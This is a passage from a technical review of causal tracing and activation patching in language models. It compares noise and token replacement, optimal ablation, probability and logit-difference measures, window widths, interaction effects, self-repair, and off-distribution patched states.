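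Noise removes both kinds of information, so restoring a state may recover more of the answer under noise simply because more was lost. Replacement also adds information about a different subject. With Kinkakuji Temple in the prompt, the unrestored states push the model towards Kyoto, and a few clean MLP outputs have to outweigh them to make Paris the answer again. Under noise, the unrestored states probably don't push towards any single wrong answer so consistently.

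How much this matters for Meng and colleagues' hypothesis depends on which explanation is right. If noise breaks the model, some of the peak around layer 16 may be an artefact. If noise just removes more information, the peak is real, but part of it may reflect the model identifying what kind of thing the subject is rather than recalling the particular fact. The comparison on PairedFacts cannot show which explanation is right.

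An experimenter can use this selectivity by choosing what to vary. In Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces the landmark, while using an Italian version of the prompt traces the language. Changing "the city of" to "the country of" traces the part of the model that selects which attribute to recall. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying a range of corrupted prompts. The choice of which token to corrupt also matters. In the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda missed at least two of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John". When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every combination of method and measure.

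A poor replacement is usually easy to detect. If the new subject has a different number of tokens, the positions in the two runs no longer correspond, and the experimenter may copy a state to the wrong place. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes pairs of unequal length for this reason, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, checks that a substituted word is still a single token. The two prompts must also have different answers, because replacing the Space Needle with another Seattle landmark would leave little total effect to recover.

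A small total effect is also the main sign of poorly chosen noise. Meng and colleagues saw a small effect with noise a third as strong as their default, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a model may recover the right answer even when the noise is only slightly weaker than the original noise. Anyone using noise should therefore report the total effect with the trace and repeat the trace at several noise levels.

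Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement, with noise as a fallback when the tokens cannot be aligned or no comparable subject exists. Researchers have only partly followed this advice. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies models that search for mathematical formulas, uses token replacement among other methods to avoid the off-distribution shifts that noise can cause. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) keeps Meng and colleagues' noise at three standard deviations. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, also use noise and report that their main pattern held at other noise levels. That check is useful, but it varies only the noise level, so it does not explain the difference between noise and replacement.

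### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a third way to remove information. They distinguish two kinds of harm from overwriting part of a model. Deletion removes information that later modules need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or reaches a state it never encountered in training. A measure of importance should capture deletion, but most methods measure both effects together.

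Their solution is to overwrite the component with a constant that does as little additional harm as possible:

a\* = the value of a that minimizes E[ L( M(X; a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the model's normal prediction for a prompt X, and M(X; a) is its prediction when the component has the value a. L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E averages over the prompts. Because a\* is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular one. Any other replacement that ignores the prompt must do at least as much damage, and Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing. The excess can be large. For the median component in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from setting the component to zero and 33.0% of the loss from setting it to its average value.

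To trace factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with constants instead of adding noise. They trained the constants by gradient descent on 60% of the prompts and compared the two methods on the rest. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while the constants lowered it to 8.7%. Li and Janson then restored windows of five layers and measured what share of the lost probability this recovered.

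| Restored in the corrupted run | Share recovered, noise | Share recovered, optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, last token of the prompt (best window) | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| MLPs, all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| MLPs, last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

With optimal ablation, the late site becomes much more localized. Its best window covers layers 30 to 34, and attention windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recover an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. The early site looks weaker. Restoring MLPs at the last subject token achieves more than half the effect of restoring them at every subject token under noise, but less than a third with optimal ablation. Li and Janson take this as some evidence against Meng and colleagues' view that the last subject token is a uniquely important early site, and suggest that earlier subject tokens may matter more than previously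 thought.

Li and Janson train the constant separately for each component they restore, choosing the value that brings the restored run closest to the clean one. Each score therefore describes how much a component can recover under the most favourable conditions. Scores are harder to compare between components because two components may have different corrupted runs. The method also takes more work than adding noise, because it needs a training set and an optimization for each component. It is most useful where no suitable replacement subject exists.

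### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues scored each restoration by the probability of the right answer. The alternative is to take the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and subtract the logit of a chosen wrong answer from that of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda rescale this logit difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1.

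The conversion from logits to probabilities is exponential, which distorts comparisons between components. Suppose the right answer starts at a probability of 8.47%, the average in Meng and colleagues' corrupted runs. If a restoration raises its logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability rises by 11.6 percentage points; if it raises the logit by 2, the probability rises by 32.1 points. Doubling the effect on the logit almost triples the effect on the probability, so the strongest sites look more dominant than they are.

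Zhang and Nanda restored MLP windows at every token and summed the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Under noise, the last subject token matters more than the middle ones when measured by probability, but less when measured by logit difference. The table also gives some support to Meng and colleagues, because both ratios are higher under token replacement than under noise. Token replacement weakens the evidence for particular layers, but not the evidence that the last subject token matters more than the others.

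Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two such attention heads in the indirect-object task and called them negative name movers. Restoring either head in a corrupted run should make the right name less likely, but a probability already close to zero can barely fall. The starting values below are averages from Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, and the fall of 2 in the logit is an invented example.

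| Corruption | Probability before | After the logit falls by 2 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the repeated name | 13% | 2.0% | −11.0 |
| Repeated name swapped for the other | 3% | 0.4% | −2.6 |
| All names replaced at random | 0.05% | 0.007% | −0.04 |

The logit difference falls by 2 in every row. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for token replacement meant a fall of about 2.7 points in probability. They therefore missed one of the negative name movers, which lowered the probability by 2.2 points out of a possible 3. With random names, they detected neither head using probability but still detected both using logit difference. Finding no negative effects on probability in a factual trace is therefore weak evidence that no component suppresses the answer, especially if the corruption was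 thorough.

Logit difference can produce false positives because it rises when the right answer's logit increases or the wrong answer's logit decreases. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the corrupted model probably gives the wrong answer a higher logit, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that logit and look like a recovery. They advise checking the two logits separately.

Lu and colleagues did so in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces a layer's single MLP with many smaller networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Restoring one expert's contribution at the last token of the prompt raised the logit difference by 0.463. The right answer's logit rose by 0.394 and the wrong answer's fell by 0.069, so most of the gain came from the right answer. Even so, the right answer never became the model's top prediction, which shows that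 a higher logit difference does not mean the model would now answer correctly.

The result also depends on which wrong answer is compared with the right one. With token replacement, the natural choice is the replacement subject's answer. Noise has no natural choice, so Zhang and Nanda used the paired prompt's answer for both methods. Lu and colleagues used the false object from CounterFact. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for the location of Virginia State Route 33, and the wrong answer is "Milan". Restoring a hidden state that only indicates somewhere in America could raise the difference between the scores for "Virginia" and "Milan", but it probably would not if the wrong answer were another American state.

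Expressing effects as shares can also mislead, because a small denominator can make any effect look large. Zhang and Nanda found this problem in Stolfo and colleagues' measure for arithmetic, which divides by the right answer's probability in the corrupted run. Token replacement makes that probability tiny, which produced an extremely pronounced peak. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, limits extreme recovery scores because the total effect of the noise is sometimes close to zero. Li and Janson instead divide one average over all prompts by another, so a single prompt with almost no total effect cannot dominate the result.

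Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, which takes little extra work once the runs are complete. Where the measures disagree, they trust logit difference most. They advise against accuracy and rank for an exploratory trace, because these change only when the right answer overtakes another token. Many components may contribute to that change, but accuracy and rank show an effect only for the one that happens to move the answer past the other token.

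### How many layers to restore together

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers at a time because restoring a single layer had almost no effect. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses the same width for the same reason. If the ten layers each make a small, independent contribution, the effect of restoring them together should roughly equal the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda compared the two for each window in GPT-2 XL, using noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in the original experiment.

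| Window width | Joint peak divided by summed peak |
|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15, and wider windows made it more pronounced. Zhang and Nanda offer two possible reasons why restoring several MLPs together has a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one separately. Restoring one MLP leaves its neighbours adding corrupted outputs, whereas restoring a window replaces all the MLP outputs within it and may stop corrupted information from passing through those layers. Alternatively, several layers may together carry out a step that none can complete alone.

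Measuring probability can also make the joint effect of several layers exceed the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two layers each independently raise the right answer's logit by 1, and its probability starts at 8.47%. Each layer alone adds 11.6 percentage points, for a sum of 23.3, but together they add 32.1, which is 1.38 times the sum. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across their combinations of window size, corruption and measure, including logit difference.

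Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, found similar interactions in GPT-2 small using tests of gender bias. When they copied corrupted states into a clean run, the reverse of Meng and colleagues' procedure, the joint effect of two components differed from the sum of their separate effects. The components with the largest individual effects therefore did not always form the best group. In GPT-2 XL, they selected 40% of the attention heads in two ways. The individually strongest heads scored 0.539 on the paper's measure of bias, and a group chosen by a joint search scored 0.576.

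Wide windows blur the location of an effect. With ten-layer windows, each MLP falls in ten neighbouring windows, so even a single decisive layer would produce a broad peak. The layers that matter may also not be adjacent. Using optimal ablation, Li and Janson found that attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% at the last token of the prompt, far more than the other layers. A five-layer window covering these three would also include layers 31 and 33 and combine the effects of all five.

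Windows near either end of the model contain fewer layers, which can make effects in the middle look stronger. This cannot explain Meng and colleagues' peak in GPT-2 XL, where only nine of the 48 windows are incomplete. But in a model with 12 layers, only three windows would have the full width. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small. A peak that appears at only one width is weak evidence for a location.

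Two corruptions, two measures and three window widths give twelve versions of the same trace, and an experimenter who looks at all of them can easily pick the one with the clearest peak. Lu and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by choosing a layer on 128 facts and testing it on another 128. In Mixtral-8x7B, one of their two models, they chose layer 19, but layer 21 did slightly better on the new facts (0.496 against 0.457), and they concluded that the effect belonged to a broader band of middle layers. Splitting the facts this way would also work for choosing the corruption, the measure and the window.

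## What a successful restoration shows

Suppose that, with a given corruption, measure and window, restoring one hidden state at "le" brings "Seattle" back. That state was then enough to recover the answer in the corrupted run. Testing whether the model needs the state when the prompt is intact takes the opposite experiment. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt, overwrites the same state with its value from the corrupted run, and checks whether the answer survives. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two experiments denoising and noising, and warn that neither result implies the other.

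Whether a state is "enough" or "needed" depends on the rest of the run. A restored state is enough only in combination with everything the corruption left intact, such as the words "is in downtown", and a state is needed only relative to a run in which everything else is clean. Both are also matters of degree. The best single state in Meng and colleagues' traces recovers at most 47% of the total effect, so on average it is not enough by itself.

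### Two components

A toy model shows how much the results of the two experiments can differ. The right answer has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.8. Two components, A and B, lie between the prompt and the answer.

Suppose either component is enough, so that the probability of the correct answer is 0.9 when at least one of A and B has its clean value and 0.1 when both are corrupted. Restoring either one alone raises the probability by 0.8, so the two gains sum to 1.6, twice the total effect. Yet corrupting only one of them in the clean run does not lower the probability, because the other is enough to keep it at 0.9.

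Now suppose that the model needs both A and B. Restoring one has no effect while the other remains corrupted, and corrupting either one causes the full drop of 0.8. Finally, A and B might form a chain, in which A feeds B and only B feeds the answer.

| How A and B are connected | Gain from restoring either one | Loss from corrupting either one |
|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both are required | 0 | 0.8 |
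| A feeds B, which feeds the answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Restoration alone can't distinguish a chain, where one component passes information to the other, from a redundant pair, where either component is enough. Both give the same results when components are restored, although the chain breaks if either component fails and the redundant pair does not. Meng and colleagues only restored components in their traces. If restoring either of two subject tokens brings the answer back, the trace doesn't show whether one token passes its information to the other or each is a backup for the other.

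A failed restoration is also ambiguous. Restoring a single MLP in GPT-2 XL had almost no effect. This would happen if MLPs were irrelevant, but also if the model needed several of them at once.

### When a component's effect depends on the rest of the model

Statisticians call the gap between the two experiments an interaction effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive it for activation patching. For a component M and an output score Y:

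loss from corrupting M = gain from restoring M + INT

INT = Y(clean run) − Y(M restored) − Y(M corrupted) + Y(corrupted run)

Here "M restored" means a corrupted run in which only M is reset to its clean value, and "M corrupted" means a clean run in which only M is set to its corrupted value. In the toy model, INT is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 if either component suffices, and 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 if both are required. For the patient in Pearl's example, INT is 70 − 30 − 40 + 20 = 20 points.

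The indirect effect in causal tracing is the gain from restoring components in a corrupted run, so it contains no interaction term and misses every contribution that depends on other components being clean. The interaction term enters when researchers instead corrupt components in a clean run, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe as the current default.

Their results on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small contain both patterns. In each of 1,000 prompt pairs, they replaced the names in the corrupted prompt so that none occurred twice. Restoring one name-mover head (head 9 in layer 9) raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head, but corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294. This is close to the case in which either component suffices.

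Nine other heads detect the repeated name and help pass on its position. All nine ranked among the 26 most important of the model's 144 heads when heads were corrupted one at a time, but only one did when heads were restored one at a time. A researcher who had relied on restorations, as causal tracing does, would have missed the other eight.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by each of the two experiments and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical order. The rankings disagree more for some prompts than for others.

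| Task | Difference between the two prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names change roles | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One gendered word | 0.603 |
| Comparing years | A substantially different prompt | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | New names, none repeated | 0.509 |

In larger models the agreement was sometimes much lower, at 0.15 for the indirect-object task with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for comparing years in GPT-2 XL. Some of this may be noise, because most heads do very little on a given task and small errors can change their order. But the disagreement also affects components that matter, such as the nine heads above.

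Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the interaction:

|INT| ≤ (change in M) × (change in what bypasses M) × (maximum curvature)

The two changes are distances between the clean and corrupted values. The part that bypasses M is everything else that reaches the same point in the running sum, including the sum itself. Curvature measures how far the rest of the model, up to and including the output score, departs from a linear response. If the prompts are nearly identical, both distances are small and so is the limit. If the rest of the model responds linearly, the interaction is zero at any distance. In a direct test on six heads, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the head's clean and patched outputs.

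Vig and colleagues were surprised that their direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect. The limit could also explain this result, since changing a single gendered word moves the internal states only a little. But the correlation of 0.603 on gender bias suggests that this explanation is incomplete, at least for the order of the attention heads.

None of these tasks is factual recall, so the size of the interactions in Meng and colleagues' experiment is still unknown. Noise at three standard deviations moves the subject's embeddings a long way, and scoring by probability adds further curvature. Both could make the interactions large, though this doesn't prove that they are. Measuring them takes little compute, because an ordinary trace already supplies three of the four terms in INT. The fourth requires a clean run with the state corrupted, which for the Space Needle prompt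 means 336 more runs per noise sample.

### Models that compensate for damage

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) provides empirical evidence of redundancy. It tested a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact, and measured each layer's importance at the last token of the prompt in two ways.

Because the final state is a sum, one can calculate how much a layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, which is called the layer's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, let the rest of the model respond, and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less than the direct effect, even though the replacement could also have disrupted later layers and lowered the logit further.

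McGrath and colleagues found two reasons for this. In some cases, a later attention layer increased its contribution, as when layer 20 partly made up for the loss of layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect. In other cases, late MLPs had been lowering the predicted token's logit, and lowered it less once the removed attention layer was no longer raising it. For removals in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The 70% therefore overstates how much other attention layers compensated. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

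If an attention layer adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the attention output lowers the logit by only 0.3. Restoring that output in a corrupted run raises the logit by only 0.3, so both experiments understate the attention layer's contribution. A backup attention layer distorts only the removal experiment. It has no clean information to supply in the corrupted run, so restoring the main layer there shows that layer's full effect. But restoring the backup may have just as large an effect, even if the backup contributes little in the intact model. A successful restoration can therefore identify a component that is able to supply the answer but normally doesn't.

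McGrath and colleagues intervened on whole layers at the last token, so their figures are relevant to the late site but do not test the early site. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that is not lost when the head's output is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

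Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens the model overcorrected and did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect gave almost no indication of how much replacing the head would worsen the model's predictions.

Part of the repair requires no response from any other head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final hidden state by a number proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head's output usually shortens the state, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda express the change in the right token's logit as:

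Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

S and S′ are the divisors before and after the replacement, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 15 and the lost direct effect is 0.5 (both invented), and S/S′ is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

On average across many layers, LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda call this figure directional rather than precise. They conclude that some self-repair may be a by-product of pushing a model into states it never normally reaches. They still see value in such experiments because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Even a large fractional error in the measured effects may therefore leave the list of important components unchanged, although borderline components are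 more likely to be wrongly included or left out.

More recent evidence suggests that later layers counteract earlier ones even in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the running sum on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the contributions are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The strength of the later layer's correction also changed when the experimenters changed the strength of the earlier contribution.

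Restoring one layer's output in such a model may thus trigger a correction that hides part of the restoration's effect. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it casts no doubt on the original traces, but it is a specific reason why single-layer results from GPT-2 may not apply to newer models.

### Causes that a single test misses

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that patching experiments rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Philosophers have long known that this test can miss redundant causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by this test neither rock caused the break. Likewise, an experimenter who corrupts two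 redundant components one at a time would see no effect from either.

In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Backup heads work this way, and a second round of tests can reveal them. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated the simultaneous kind, in which both rocks hit together, in a large language model. The effects of components with similar roles usually add up, so each component's share can be measured.

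Restoring components one at a time would find two components that can each recover the correct answer alone, but it would miss two that recover it only together. Averaging over more prompts or noise samples would not correct this.

Mueller's other concern is that causal dependence does not always pass along a chain. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the hiker does not survive because of the boulder. Similarly, one component in a language model may strongly affect a second, which strongly affects the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output.

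Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small model that continues numbered lists. Marks and colleagues had traced this behaviour to a set of features, which are interpretable directions in the model's activations. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next item in a sequence, but the analysis showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller reran the analysis with that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's prediction. This showed that features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which in turn fed features for increasing lists.

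Factual recall could have the same gap between a component's effect on internal states and its effect on the final answer. An early MLP that helps combine "Space", "Need" and "le" may strongly affect the state at layer 15, yet restoring it may recover little of the probability of "Seattle". A trace scored only by the final answer would make this MLP look irrelevant. Using internal states as outcomes can reveal its role, but it also turns up many components that contribute little to the behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

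### Carrying, computing and storing

A successful restoration leaves unclear both which components matter and what the restored state was doing. A state carries the fact if later modules can produce the answer from information in it. A module computes the fact if it turns an input that lacks the answer into an output that has it. Weights store the fact if they hold the link between subject and object.

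Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patched component has already received clean inputs from all earlier layers. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output recovers the answer and restoring the head's output does not, even though corrupting either one destroys the answer. Restoration therefore identifies the neuron at the end of the process but misses the head it depends on.

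The difficulty is greater with hidden states because they are running sums. Suppose three models are given the Space Needle prompt. All three have fully combined the name's tokens at "le" after layer 8, and in each, attention in layer 25 carries information from "le" to the last token.

- In model 1, the MLP in layer 9 adds "Seattle" to the state at "le".
- In model 2, the MLP in layer 20 adds it.
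- In model 3, no module adds "Seattle" at "le". Attention copies the landmark's identity to the last token, where the MLP in layer 30 supplies the city.

In each model, restoring the state at "le" after any layer from 8 to 24 recovers the answer. Restoring a clean state from layer 8 works in model 2 because the MLP in layer 20 still processes it, and in model 3 because the later layers need only the identity of the landmark. The traces at "le" would be identical across the three models, even though the fact enters at a different place in each and, in model 3, at a different token.

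The early site in GPT-2 XL could therefore mark the layers in which the name is complete and attention has not yet finished reading it. That would be a useful finding about timing, but it would not locate the module that supplies the fact. The severing test distinguishes these three models because freezing the MLPs at "le" would change the trace at different layers in models 1 and 2 and leave it unchanged in model 3. However, the test would not distinguish an MLP that adds "Seattle" from one that completes the name.

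A successful restoration also leaves open where a fact is stored, because a module may finish a computation that depends on links stored elsewhere. For example, the weights of layer 6 might link the Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair, and those of layer 17 might link that fair to Seattle. Layer 17 would then compute the answer, but neither layer alone would store the link from the landmark to the city. *Weight Patching* (2026), which proposes a method for finding the source of a behaviour in a model's weights, describes activation patching as finding where information takes effect during a run, which may be a place that routes or collects it rather than the source. Causal tracing leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not directly test claims about what they store.

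### What several interventions can settle

A defender of causal tracing can accept all this and reply that researchers can address most of these ambiguities with experiments beyond a single restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in both directions, and Mueller agrees. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the size and sign of the interaction to diagnose how a component depends on the others.

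| Open question | Experiment | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| Are A and B a chain or a redundant pair? | Restore each alone, then corrupt each alone | Corruption is costly in a chain and harmless in a redundant pair |
| Does the model need A and B together? | Restore them separately, then jointly | Only the joint restoration recovers the answer |
| Is a component idle or a backup? | Corrupt it alone, then again with the main component already corrupted | A backup's effect grows |
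| Do later MLPs at the same token contribute? | Restore the state while freezing those MLPs at their corrupted outputs | The recovery shrinks if they do |
| Does A affect the answer directly or through B? | Send A's clean output only to the answer, then only to B | The path that recovers the answer is the one that matters |
| Does an early component help build a later state? | Restore it and measure the later state instead of the answer | The later state moves towards its clean value |

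Ordinary patching cannot separate a component's direct effect from one that passes through another component. Path patching addresses this by sending the component's output to only one chosen destination.

The backup test is worth the extra work because it can show which components a head interacts with. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by only 0.05. When the name movers were already corrupted, it lowered the difference by 0.31, which identifies the head as a backup. Three other heads from Wang and colleagues' list of backups looked like stronger candidates because restoring them had a much larger effect than corrupting them, but their effects hardly changed when the name movers were corrupted. The gap between restoring and corrupting had shown that these three heads interacted with something, but it could not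 identify the partner.

Testing every pair of hidden states would take a long time. The Space Needle grid has 336 states and therefore 56,280 pairs. At the speed given in Arora's notebook, restoring each pair once would take up to an hour. Repeating this for 1,000 prompts with ten noise samples each would take up to about 9,300 hours, and testing pairs would still miss any effect that requires restoring three states.

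A researcher with a definite hypothesis needs far fewer runs. Meng and colleagues' hypothesis concerns the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, and restoring the MLP outputs in layers 13 to 22 there recovered about a third of the total effect. The natural companion experiment is to corrupt the same ten outputs in a clean run. A large drop in the correct answer's probability would show that the model depends on those MLPs for these prompts. If the probability barely fell, the MLPs would be one of several routes to the answer, and GPT-2 XL could produce it without them.

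## Checking whether the intervention creates unnatural states

Restoring or corrupting a component puts the model in a state that no prompt produced. The experimenter assumes that the later layers respond much as they would on ordinary text. But the patched state may be off-distribution, unlike any the model reaches by itself, and the later layers may then produce "Seattle" by a route the model never uses on an intact prompt. The mediation claim would still be correct, but recovering the answer would not be evidence of how the model normally recalls the fact. The name-mover heads that split their attention under noise may be a sign of this problem.

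### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a circle to show how easily patching produces unnatural states. Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates and, on ordinary prompts, always falls within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle. Each coordinate has an ordinary value, but the combination never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes prevents patching from producing a state outside the shape.

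Whether the departure matters depends on what the next layer does with it. If that layer uses only the first coordinate, it treats (1, 1) the same as (1, 0), and the departure is harmless. But the layer might also contain a unit that outputs the sum of the coordinates minus 1.5, or zero if the result is negative. Inside the circle the sum is at most about 1.41, so the unit outputs zero on every ordinary prompt. At (1, 1) it outputs 0.5. If this output pushes the model towards the expected answer, the patch succeeds through a unit that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Grant and colleagues call such a unit a hidden pathway, and departures that activate one "pernicious".

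The paper's example uses mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of states to a state from one of them. In a small network, natural states of class A score 0.25 or 0.5, and those of class B score 0. Adding the difference to the two class B states gives them scores of 0.5 and 0.25, the same scores as natural class A states. But the score of 0.5 comes entirely from a unit that is inactive in every natural state of either class, which can't be detected from the output.

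A hidden pathway can also have effects the experimenter doesn't see. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a variable for the context. The patched state still led to class A in some contexts, but in others it led to class C, which no natural state would have produced there. They recommend testing an intervention in several contexts and reporting any departure from natural states that later layers could respond to. They also stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. A hidden pathway undermines a claim about the model's normal mechanism, but not the claim that changing a state can change the answer.

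### How far common interventions move states

Grant and colleagues examined distributed alignment search (DAS), among other methods. DAS uses gradient descent to find directions in a model's internal state that encode a chosen variable. The experimenter copies only the part of the state along those directions from one run into another and counts how often the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

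Grant and colleagues tested a version of DAS on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, and tested mean-difference patching and sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sparse autoencoders rebuild a hidden state from a small number of learned features. For each method, they compared the altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to match the other set. With all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. Grant and colleagues note that this does not make the methods invalid. Causal tracing differs from all three methods because it replaces a whole hidden state with one from another run.

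To address this, they propose a training penalty called the Counterfactual Latent loss, which pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states that have the intended values of the variables. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the distance without making DAS less accurate. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a modified form of the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

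Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller departure from natural states can still activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also works only for interventions that involve training. Ordinary restoration copies a saved vector and has no trained parameters for the penalty to adjust.

### The dispute over patching part of a state

Researchers had already disagreed about trained interventions. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that patching along a single direction can create an "interpretability illusion", and they built a tiny network to show how. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs the third value plus twice the second, which equals x. The first value is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0, and the third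 carries the signal.

Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter patches from a run in which it was 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two hidden values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output rises from 1 to 5, matching the other run, even though the third value, which carries the signal, stays the same. The first value, which is disconnected from the output, differs by 4 between the two runs. The patch adds half of that difference to the dormant second value, which does affect the output.

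Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find directions that encode which of the two names comes first, one in the MLP of layer 8 and one in the hidden state after that layer. Earlier work had found no significant contribution from this MLP. They measured how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. A patch that removes more than 100% makes the model prefer the wrong name on average, as intended.

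| Patched at the last token, layer 8 | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

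The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP has the opposite of the intended effect. The direction in the hidden state passes both checks. For the hidden state, "disconnected" means the part that does not affect where the three name movers attend. MLP activations can have many disconnected dimensions. This MLP has 3,072 neurons, but its second matrix turns their activations into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on its output.

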